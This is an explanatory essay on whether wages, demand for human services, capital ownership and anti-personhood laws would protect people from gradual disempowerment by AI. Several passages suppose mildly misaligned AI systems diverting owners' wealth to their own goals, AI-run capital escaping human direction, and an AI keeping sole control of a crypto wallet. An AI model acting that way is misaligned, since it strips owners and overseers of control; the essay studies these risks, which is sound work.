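In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They thought this might be the first summer in which enough firms used AI to affect graduates' employment. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of official US unemployment figures. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike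 in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

This is compatible with the 19% gap, because young people who cannot get an exposed job may take another. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Unemployment figures also don't measure the quality of the jobs people settle for. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve figures showing that 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026, while 42% were underemployed, typically in jobs that don't require a degree.

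Other recent studies also find little effect on total employment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young Americans both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that firms using AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms. Esposito and Zhang found no link across American workplaces between exposure to language models and either job creation or job losses up to early 2026. They point out that this result is consistent both with AI spreading slowly and with AI having no effect on jobs.

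These studies measure the number of jobs, but the skeptics' argument depends on whether people or AI do the new work. Esposito and Zhang cite research showing that people are starting 10% to 20% more businesses in industries where AI can help with founding a company. New firms created millions of jobs in the computing era, but today's may create fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. A more direct test would be to list the tasks that have appeared since 2022, as Autor and colleagues did with job titles, and measure how many AI has done from the start.

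## Demand for human-made goods and human company

Customers sometimes want a person to do a job even when a machine could do it. Even if a robot could play a violin concerto without a wrong note, concertgoers might still buy tickets to hear a violinist. Skeptics make the same point about care, teaching, sport, worship and friendship. If they are right, people will keep some paid work that even a general AI could not take over.

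A customer may want a human for any of three reasons:

- *The human does it better.* A patient may choose a human therapist because she gives better advice. This reason disappears if AI catches up.
- *The customer prefers a human at equal quality.* A reader may pay more for a novel because a person wrote it. This can outlast improvements in AI, provided the reader knows who wrote what and the AI's novels are not much better or cheaper.
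- *The human's involvement is the product.* Chess fans follow Magnus Carlsen although software plays better chess. Better AI cannot supply the same thing, though it may supply something else that fans would rather do with their evening.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, uses the term "relational sector" for all work in which human involvement adds to the value of what the customer buys. He includes nurses, teachers, childcare workers and clergy as well as artists. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a doctor who still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient after AI has taken over her other tasks. If patients pay more to hear the diagnosis from her, her job belongs to the relational sector.

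Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. But the automation may just have made the service worse, in which case the baristas' jobs are safe only until the machines improve.

### How spending could shift

The share of American workers who farm has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much of it, they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make everything it can produce cheaper in the same way, and expects people to spend the savings on services they want a human to provide.

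Whether spending shifts toward human services depends on two elasticities. The income elasticity of human services is the percentage by which spending on them rises when incomes rise by 1%. If it is above one, these services take a growing share of people's budgets as incomes rise. The price elasticity of machine-made goods measures how much more of them people buy when they get cheaper. If it is below one, people buy less than twice as much when the price halves, so they spend less on these goods and have money left over.

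Imas takes his evidence on income from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which studied household spending in the United States and India and the post-war history of 39 countries. According to Imas, rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and services, and changing prices explain the rest. He adds that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

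He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that it will not fall to zero. He also limits the argument to rich countries, because many poorer countries depend on producing the goods that AI would make cheap.

The economist Philip Trammell tests the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He assumes that machines make everything except the services people want from humans, and writes a person's satisfaction as:

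satisfaction = *N* × (1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*K* is the amount of machine-made goods, *L* is the amount of human services, and *N* is the most satisfaction machine-made goods could give. Prices follow the value of one more unit, which is e^(−*K*/*N*) for machine-made goods and e^(−*L*) for human services. Suppose *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows. If nobody invents new goods, *N* stays fixed, say at 10. If machines keep inventing things worth having, *N* may grow as fast as *K*.

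| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Labour share if *N* stays at 10 | Labour share if *N* grows with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If the range of goods is fixed, people eventually have so much of everything that one more machine-made item is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on human services. But if the range keeps expanding, the labour share falls towards zero, even though people like human services as much as before. The labour share rises if doubling the supply of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, and falls if it cuts that value by less.

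Trammell thinks the range of goods will expand. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become vastly richer, but they spent the money on cars and smartphones, and almost none of it goes to singers. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

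Imas replies that machine-made shirts and chairs won in the past because most households were too poor to care who made them, and that this changes once basic goods are cheap enough. He points to billionaires, who buy things like handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers, in a comment on Imas's essay, that the rich have spent more on such things since the Dark Ages, yet the share has stayed tiny even though everyone has become far richer. The spending of today's rich reflects their choices among the goods available now, and AI would change what is available.

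Both men cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Yet the American labour share fell as the country grew richer, which Hubmer attributes to technology continually creating new uses for capital. The spending pattern supports Imas's claim about tastes, but the fall shows that such tastes have not been enough to hold up the labour share.

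The time people have also limits their demand for human work. A concert takes an evening whatever the ticket costs, and Trammell expects the alternatives to become so good that people might turn down a free concert. He notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and argues that those who can afford a Waymo would not take even a free Uber.

Trammell admits that sport and chess may prove him wrong. Imas told Patel that the labour share would fall to zero if new machine-made goods grew fast enough, and that nobody has measured the elasticities needed to settle the question.

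### What buyers pay for

In surveys, most people say they value human work more than AI work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents would pay extra for creative work made by a human. Experiments with real money give less support to skeptics of gradual disempowerment.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Half believed that a well-regarded novelist had written it, and the other half knew that an AI had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents. Over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they did not pay more for it. However,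 these readers were already halfway through, and might have declined to start a story labelled as AI-written.

Labelling a work as AI-made doesn't always lower its ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) showed 254 readers very short stories labelled as human-written or AI-written, and the labels did not systematically change average ratings. Readers did assume that the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

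*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most direct test. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a second AI gave the agent a single instruction and never tried out the result. Other participants then bid real money to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it.

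In the study where amateurs designed the games, players bid 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Games by professional designers and content creators did better than the amateurs' but were still 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's. The designers had expected their games to beat the AI's, the professionals by 17 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game.

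Telling players whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference to what they paid. Across the studies, players bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Players who weren't told couldn't guess, since they thought AI-designed and human-designed games were about equally likely to be human work. In this market, the human designers were not better, and buyers did not favour them for being human.

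Without labels, people who prefer human-made work can end up choosing AI-made work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell human-made pictures from AI-made ones. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, whether or not a human had made it. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 readers who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the AI's above the human ones. Their review of earlier work finds that an AI label lowers the appeal of music, as it does for paintings, but this evidence comes from ratings, not purchases.

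Customers who prefer human work need labels they can trust, and many human workers may not qualify for the label those customers want. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art less when AI was involved, even if it had only assisted a human artist.

Imas has stronger evidence for a human premium. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by 21%. However, Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% figure, and his essay gives no sample sizes. People may care more about the maker of a unique object on their wall than about the designer of a game they play for a minute. But a taste for owning what others can't have does not always create work for people. Trammell points out that the rich can also compete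 for historical artefacts, natural beaches or sports teams.

None of these experiments tested demand for care, teaching or friendship, where human involvement is most plausibly what people want. A better test would offer patients or parents the same service with and without a human, at different prices, and repeat the offer as the AI version improved. Imas told Patel that economists need this kind of data.

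### Whether the preference would last

Even if people today would pay a great deal for human company, the skeptic's argument holds only if their grandchildren feel the same way after growing up with AI tutors, entertainers and companions.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is fairly confident that people would keep control of their culture. AI may supply most of it, but if people still have most of the money, their choices will determine which songs, stories and companions succeed. Kulveit replies that culture also shapes what consumers want, so whoever supplies most of it influences demand. A woman who had an AI companion as a child might see no reason to pay for a human one as an adult. Her spending would then reduce the human share of culture, even though she had all the purchasing power Davidson expects.

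Davidson answers that people would notice harmful culture, because those whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status. Those who chose culture that was good for them would do well, and others would copy them. He adds that people have strong biological instincts against dying, so a culture hostile to human survival would be hard to sell. He doesn't consider these arguments conclusive, and he thinks they would be much weaker if people had already lost their money and legal protections.

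Davidson's points about instinct and imitation make it hard to believe that people would gladly starve for the sake of AI, but they are less convincing about subtler changes. A person who prefers AI friends may seem happy, and culture partly determines what counts as doing well. In his attempt at the strongest case for the opposing view, people choose assistants that play down the risks and come to think it fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects. He thinks this could happen if AI systems were mildly misaligned, but considers it far less likely if they were truthful and served their users' real interests.

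Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find a job or when their votes stop mattering, but they judge changes in culture by preferences that the same culture has formed. AI could replace people as makers of culture, as editors and curators who decide what spreads, and as friends and mentors who help others work out what they value. Sahoo considers the loss of human friends and mentors the most profound of these changes. If Sahoo is right, consumer boycotts offer little protection, because customers would not refuse what is on offer unless they wanted something else.

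A weakness of this argument is that it can treat people's contentment as a sign that something is wrong. People have always absorbed their tastes from the culture around them, so a new taste doesn't prove that anyone has captured them. But Sahoo also proposes measurements that don't depend on how people feel, such as the share of widely consumed works created mainly by humans, and how much people talk with each other compared with how much they talk with AI. If people talked with each other less but remained highly satisfied, it would show that their preference for human company was not as fixed as the skeptic's argument requires, though not that they had lost anything.

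### The leverage of a human niche

Like high wages, a large income from human services would not by itself give workers leverage. In the most favourable case in the table, human workers receive 99% of all spending. Yet under Trammell's formula, if they all stopped work, satisfaction would fall by only about 6%, from 10.6 to 10.0. Their pay is high because one more machine-made item is worth almost nothing to people who have so many. During a strike, people would still have all those items, and the factories and power stations would run as usual.

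A strike by nurses or teachers could still hurt patients and parents, who would have votes. How much this pressured the government would depend on whether it still needed those votes. Today, a teachers' strike also keeps parents from their jobs, but that pressure would fade if employers no longer needed the parents. The state could also do without the strikers' taxes, since their customers' money would come largely from the owners of machines, whom the state could tax directly.

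Firms that sell human company, such as café chains and private schools, would depend on their staff. Patel doubts that the rest of the economy would, because machines that build factories and do research don't need human service. Even café staff might struggle to bargain for better terms, since almost anyone can replace a striker if customers only want a human to serve them. A famous singer or a child's favourite teacher is harder to replace, but Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could earn most of the income that still goes to labour.

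The doctor in Imas's example would keep her salary and perhaps her patients' trust. But the AI would have made the diagnosis, and if she refused to deliver it, the hospital would only need to find someone else who would.

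## Human ownership of capital

Skeptics who accept that AI may replace most workers often point out that people would still own capital. Capital means assets that help to produce goods or services, such as data centres, robots, land and company shares. If human work lost all its value, people could live on what their capital earns, as many pensioners and landlords do now.

### Davidson's argument

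Davidson makes the case in roughly these steps:

1. AI takes over human work, so people stop earning wages.
2. The income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital instead.
3. The owners are human, and competition does not force them to give their property to AI systems.
4. Owners don't need to understand the new economy, because AI systems can invest for them.
5. People as a group therefore keep their share of income, and their economic power with it.

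The second step would fail if AI systems earned wages and saved them. Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of running the AI, leaving it nothing to save, because firms can quickly build more compute and run more AI workers on it. A commenter on his essay objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages would probably stay a little above running costs, and added that governments could tax them.

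Capital would also have to remain valuable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it would, because even a very rich economy must allocate finite resources, and there are prices wherever many parties trade. The essay notes that talent is currently hard to buy. An owner who could rent any skill by the hour would therefore get more from each dollar than owners do today.

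Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a stronger version of the fourth step. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when AI took over the work. If people owned all the capital at that point, they would keep all of it.

Davidson's conclusion is about people as a group, and he thinks only a small fraction of them would have significant capital.

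### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote the best-known reply before Davidson's essay appeared. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares people living off an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned almost all the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to profit from industry. But they lost their dominance within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

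Millidge's main explanation is that capital changed form. The aristocrats owned farmland, but the growth came from factories and railways, and industrialists who started with much less overtook them. The same could happen to today's owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel point out that the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City, for example, does not help produce chips, robots or energy.

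One commenter on a LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived, omitting the French royals and the Qing dynasty. But Millidge doesn't claim that aristocrats became poor. He thinks many of their descendants live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine but far less power. He expects something similar for people in an AI economy, which would be relative disempowerment.

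A more serious weakness is that the industrialists worked for themselves, whereas AI systems might work for their owners. Another reader argued that if AI could be reliably aligned without making it less competitive, people would probably keep most of the capital. The situation would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

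Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI agents that act independently of people. He thinks such agents are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile users, or firms gradually giving their systems more autonomy. He favors preventing AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade, and support themselves without human control.

### Buying into the new economy

People who don't know which kinds of capital will matter could buy a little of everything. An index fund does this by holding shares in all the companies on a list, such as the 500 largest in America. Kulveit, replying to Davidson, raises Millidge's objection that index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological upheaval goes to new ones. No fund can hold every start-up, and some start-ups need so little money that outsiders never get to invest.

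Davidson answered that people would not be limited to index funds, because AI systems could look for promising young firms on their behalf, as venture capitalists do now. He thinks this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice.

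Stock market listings have since removed part of this obstacle. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors. OpenAI is still private, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it now expects to list in 2027.

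Going by the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic sold only about 7% of its shares when it listed and SpaceX only about 4%, and ordinary investors could buy at most about 1.5% of Anthropic in the offering. Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion by then, so its founders, staff and private backers had received most of the gains up to that point. Some of those gains reached the public indirectly through Amazon and Google, which each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion.

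Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A company spending that much needs a lot of outside money, so Millidge's point about firms that grow without investors doesn't apply to the leading AI developers, though it may apply to small firms that rent AI from them.

Trammell and Patel expect the most profitable investments to remain largely private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, partly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and that the firm would rather keep secret. Inequality could also keep firms private, since they have little reason to go public if ordinary people have hardly any money to invest. But AI might reverse the trend by making firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

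None of this explains how AI systems would come to own more than people. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that rules that stop ordinary people from investing in private firms restrict AI systems at least as much. Davidson concluded that the rules favour people who are allowed to invest. The rules therefore make his claim about humanity less reassuring for most people, but they don't refute it.

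Shares are already very unequally held. Trammell and Patel give these figures for American households' holdings of public companies in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all shares | Out of $100 in dividends, each of 100 households gets |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $4.33 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 15 cents |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2 cents |

The last column assumes equal holdings within each group, which overstates what many households own, because 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If the average household income were $100,000 and all of it came from shares held in these proportions, a household in the poorest half would receive $2,000 a year. The economy would have to grow 25-fold before that household received $50,000.

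### How a small leak could grow

To keep their economic power, people as a group must also keep almost all the new wealth. Millidge argues that some of it will go to AI systems that act on their own behalf. For example, an AI-run business that rents a site keeps whatever it earns there beyond the rent. To capture all of that surplus, the landowner would have to know exactly how much the business could afford to pay. Feudal landlords came close to this with farmland because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory would earn.

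Even small losses of human ownership compound. If 1% of people's share of wealth passes to AI systems each time the economy renews its capital, people are left with half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners have probably kept less than half of the new value in past upheavals. If people lost 50% of their share each round, they would hold less than 1% after seven rounds. But in past upheavals the newcomers were other people, so the wealth stayed in human hands. These figures therefore matter only if some businesses end up with no person in charge.

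Capital outside human direction could also grow faster than the rest. Suppose people direct 99% of all capital and theirs grows by 5% a year, while the remaining 1% grows by 10%. The two are equal when

99 × 1.05^*t* = 1 × 1.10^*t*

which happens after about 99 years. The next table shows how long it takes with other growth rates, and with a hundredth as much capital outside human direction at the start.

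| Yearly growth of capital that people don't direct | Years until it equals the rest, starting at 1% | Years until it equals the rest, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | never |
| 10% | 99 | 198 |
| 30% | 22 | 43 |

Cutting the initial leak a hundredfold only doubles the time. People might not notice any hardship, because their own capital would have grown about 125-fold over the 99 years. To keep their share permanently, they would have to prevent any capital from leaking, recover what leaks, or make sure leaked capital grows no faster than their own.

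AI-run capital can grow faster than people's capital even if AI systems are no better at investing. If all capital earns 10% and people spend half of what theirs earns, their capital grows by 5%, while an AI-run business that reinvests everything grows by 10%. Trammell and Patel describe the same process among people, in which the most patient savers eventually own almost everything once nearly all income comes from capital.

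Mowshowitz argues that people might also earn lower returns if they insist on supervising their AI systems. Davidson replies that an owner can stay competitive by letting her AI make as much money as possible without any oversight. She gives up nothing she wanted to keep if the AI is aligned, but if it is even mildly misaligned, more and more of her wealth may serve its goals. When Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines owners who can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to the systems' own goals. He finds this scenario coherent but doubts it would go so far without people intervening.

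### Owning, receiving and directing

A shopkeeper usually owns the shop, receives its income and directs how it is used, but someone can have one of these without the others. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from around the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer decides what happens to the revenue.

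A commenter objected that kings did not lose this power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way after seeing what happened in France. The commenter thought this history looked more like a violent AI takeover followed by other countries' surrender. The objection weakens Kulveit's example as a model of gradual change, but the monarchy is still a clear case of a title outlasting the power behind it.

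Anthropic's new public shareholders own part of the company but don't control it. According to The Tech Portal, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and trustees are people, so humans still direct the company. But if AI systems took over its management, the shareholders might see no change in their holdings or dividends.

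Millidge thinks owners have little control even over human managers. Managers know far more about their company than investors do, and an investor with a stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. In practice, owners can stop only the worst abuses. AI managers that were faster and better informed would leave owners with even less control.

Index funds are a harder case because their investors receive income from the companies in the fund but don't decide what those companies produce. Investors still have influence through how they spend that income. Davidson hopes that if people have all the disposable income, the economy will build chips only to the extent that they help supply what people want.

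But consumers can direct only the money that reaches them. If a company pays out 5% of its profits and reinvests the other 95%, its managers decide where most of the money goes. One commenter warned that AI-run companies could make it hard to tell whether they are investing for their owners or consuming for themselves. A data centre built for future profits may look like one that an AI wants for its own purposes. An investor who suspects this can sell her shares, but this helps her only if she can find a better-run company to invest in.

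Trust funds can take people out of decisions about capital entirely. In a trust, a trustee manages the assets, the beneficiaries receive income, and the founder sets the terms, which may outlast the founder. Trammell and Patel expect trusts and charitable foundations to own a growing share of the economy, because their rules can force them to save. American foundations must normally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times that rate.

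Suppose a woman leaves her fortune to a trust whose AI system makes every investment decision and must reinvest nine tenths of the earnings forever. Her grandchildren receive the remaining tenth and can't change the terms. The AI does what she asked, and all the income that leaves the trust goes to people. Yet no living person directs the capital, and it grows faster than the fortunes of people who spend more of their earnings. The trust could be part of the 1% in the growth example, even though no AI owns anything and the AI isn't misaligned.

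A family trust is beyond human control only if nobody can take control back. If a court can rewrite its terms or the founder's grandchildren can vote to dissolve it, the grandchildren have delegated its management but not permanently lost it. An index fund investor who can sell her shares and use the money elsewhere has kept more control than grandchildren bound by a founder's instructions that nobody can change.

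### The state behind the title

Even owners who direct their own capital need someone to enforce their claim to it. Kulveit notes that property rights depend on the state, though Americans and Britons tend to think of them as very stable. If people live on capital or taxes instead of wages, they depend more on the state's protection. Davidson asks why this would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state.

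The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that wages now limit the damage, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more. A pensioner has no wages to fall back on and may starve if she loses her pension. Davidson's question about the law is fair, and the law might not change at all, but people without wages would lose more if it failed them.

Davidson suggests that a government could make ordinary people less dependent on yearly payments from the state by giving everyone money, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Trammell and Patel also favour spreading ownership itself, through high and progressive taxes on capital, though they warn that owners would move their capital abroad unless countries acted together. If the state owned everything and sent people cash, people could still choose what to consume but would make no decisions about production.

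Either plan would give many more people an interest in defending property rights. But a government could later freeze the accounts or change the withdrawal rules, and account holders would need a way to stop it other than refusing to work.

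## Laws that deny AI legal personhood and require a human owner

The law could help people keep their property by preventing AI systems from owning any. Only a legal person can own property, make contracts, sue or be sued. People, companies, cities and even ships are legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a study of new American laws on the subject, describes two theories of legal personhood. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so the law could make almost anything a person. On the other, personhood is a bundle of separate capacities, such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm.

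AI systems are not legal persons today, and skeptics can build an argument on this:

1. Only a legal person can own property, make a binding contract or hold office in a company.
2. An AI system is not a legal person, so it always manages someone else's property and acts in someone else's name. That someone is its human principal, the person or human-run body who answers for it in law.
3. The principal can dismiss the AI, sell the assets or give the job to someone else.
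4. However much people delegate, they can therefore always take back control.

If this is right, it removes one of the dangers on Smith's list, that AI systems might one day own themselves.

### The statutes and bills

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022. The law, codified as the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It exempts companies and other bodies that Idaho recognized before July 2022. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including plants, weather and astronomical objects. These lists suggest that AI was not the legislators' main concern. Idaho's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans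 with legal rights and trees that own themselves.

In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a shorter law. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). The House passed it 93 to 2. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors explained that companies had appointed robots as chief executives and that candidates had tried to run AI systems for public office.

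Other states have considered bans without passing them. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill and in 2023 passed only a general definition of "person". Lists of states with a ban still often include North Dakota. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill died in May, according to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026). In The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*, a Missouri state senator blamed the White House for stalling his bill. He said two fellow Republicans feared losing federal money because President Trump had issued an order against "onerous" state rules on AI.

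The most detailed text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025 and which was still pending in June 2026. It would void any appointment of an AI system as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role". The state would not recognize AI as able to own or control property, bank accounts or digital assets, and would attribute these to the person responsible for the system. Owners or users would be responsible for any harm, even if they had labelled the system "aligned". Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the aim as ending "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence.

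Even this bill does not strictly require a human owner, because it defines an owner as a natural person, corporation or other legally recognized entity that controls or operates an AI system. If the owner is a corporation, one has to examine how the corporation is run to find out whether any person is in charge.

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested making some AI systems "electronic persons" that could be liable for harm. That status never became law, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the people and organizations that supply or use AI systems.

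The American laws are not permanent enough for a skeptic to rely on. A later legislature can repeal any of them, perhaps because companies have moved to a state with looser rules, and courts may strike them down. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the laws close the question permanently because none of them contains an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review.

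### A director who always agrees

Suppose Hammer Co., the imaginary manufacturer, now has a single human director. An AI system sets prices and picks suppliers and investments, and she approves whatever it proposes. If it sends her 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each.

If a company's human director follows an AI's advice every time, the laws of Idaho, Utah and Tennessee do not apply, because nobody has treated the AI as a person. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons, and the human director meets that requirement. Ohio's bill would stop the company from appointing the AI as a director, but it would not stop the human director from always following the AI's advice.

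The bill would also require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over AI that could affect people's welfare or property. Customers injured by a faulty batch of hammers could argue that 72 seconds per decision was not proper oversight. But a court would consider that argument only after someone was harmed and sued, and nobody has much reason to complain if the AI's decisions please customers and shareholders.

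Liability may even encourage a human owner to defer to the AI. If her own mistakes would cost the company $100,000 a year in damages and the AI's would cost $20,000, a careful owner would want the AI to decide.

### A company without members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American business law could let software control a company with no human owners. A founder would set up a limited liability company, whose owners are called members, and sign an operating agreement that bound it to follow a program's decisions. She would then resign as its last member. The company would still be a legal person, able to own property and sue.

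The plan might fail in practice, since many states dissolve a company that has no members for long. Two companies that owned each other might avoid this, because each would be the other's member.

Utah's law does not clearly forbid a company operated through AI, because the legal person is the company, not the software, and companies can still be legal persons. Idaho's law is harder to apply because it expressly protects only entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI and that the state should repeal the ban.

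Ohio's bill would void an AI program's role as manager of a company. It would also attribute any assets associated with the program to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. But the bill counts companies as persons, so the responsible person could be the company that the program runs.

Under Tennessee's new law, software is not a person, but the state, like Wyoming, recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, which can use software to govern themselves. These organizations usually have human members, so they differ from Bayern's company. Still, *How to Count AIs* takes the two states' statutes as a sign that the law already accepts digital governance in place of human managers.

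Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, on the grounds that algorithm-run businesses would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also worries that they would move to the places with the weakest regulation. One state's ban would then achieve little, since states and countries commonly recognize companies formed elsewhere.

### A trust and a wallet

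An AI system could also control money that it doesn't own, such as the assets of a trust. An AI that is not a legal person can't be the trustee, but the trust's founder can instruct a human trustee to follow the AI's decisions. Laws against AI personhood don't forbid this, but they leave a human trustee holding the assets. She has legal duties, and a court can give her orders or replace her.

Cryptocurrency is harder to recover. Anyone or anything with a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it, and the network does not check who that is. Under Ohio's bill, the state would not recognize an AI as controlling the wallet, but the AI could keep spending from it.

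The bill would attribute the money to the person responsible for the system's development, deployment or operation. These could be three different people, and the bill does not rank them. If a court chose one, that person would own money they could not move without the key. They could shut the AI down if they knew where it was running, but if only the AI had the key, the money would be lost.

### Companies designed for AI to run

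*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, takes almost the opposite approach to Ohio's bill. It proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued like any other company, but it would also have to disclose its owners, which many companies don't have to do.

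Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which the owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could use it to issue credentials with limited permissions to other AI systems, allowing one to read emails, for example, and another to spend up to $100. An action would bind the company only if it carried a valid credential. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the credential back to the company and its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud. Arbel and his colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public dealings and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

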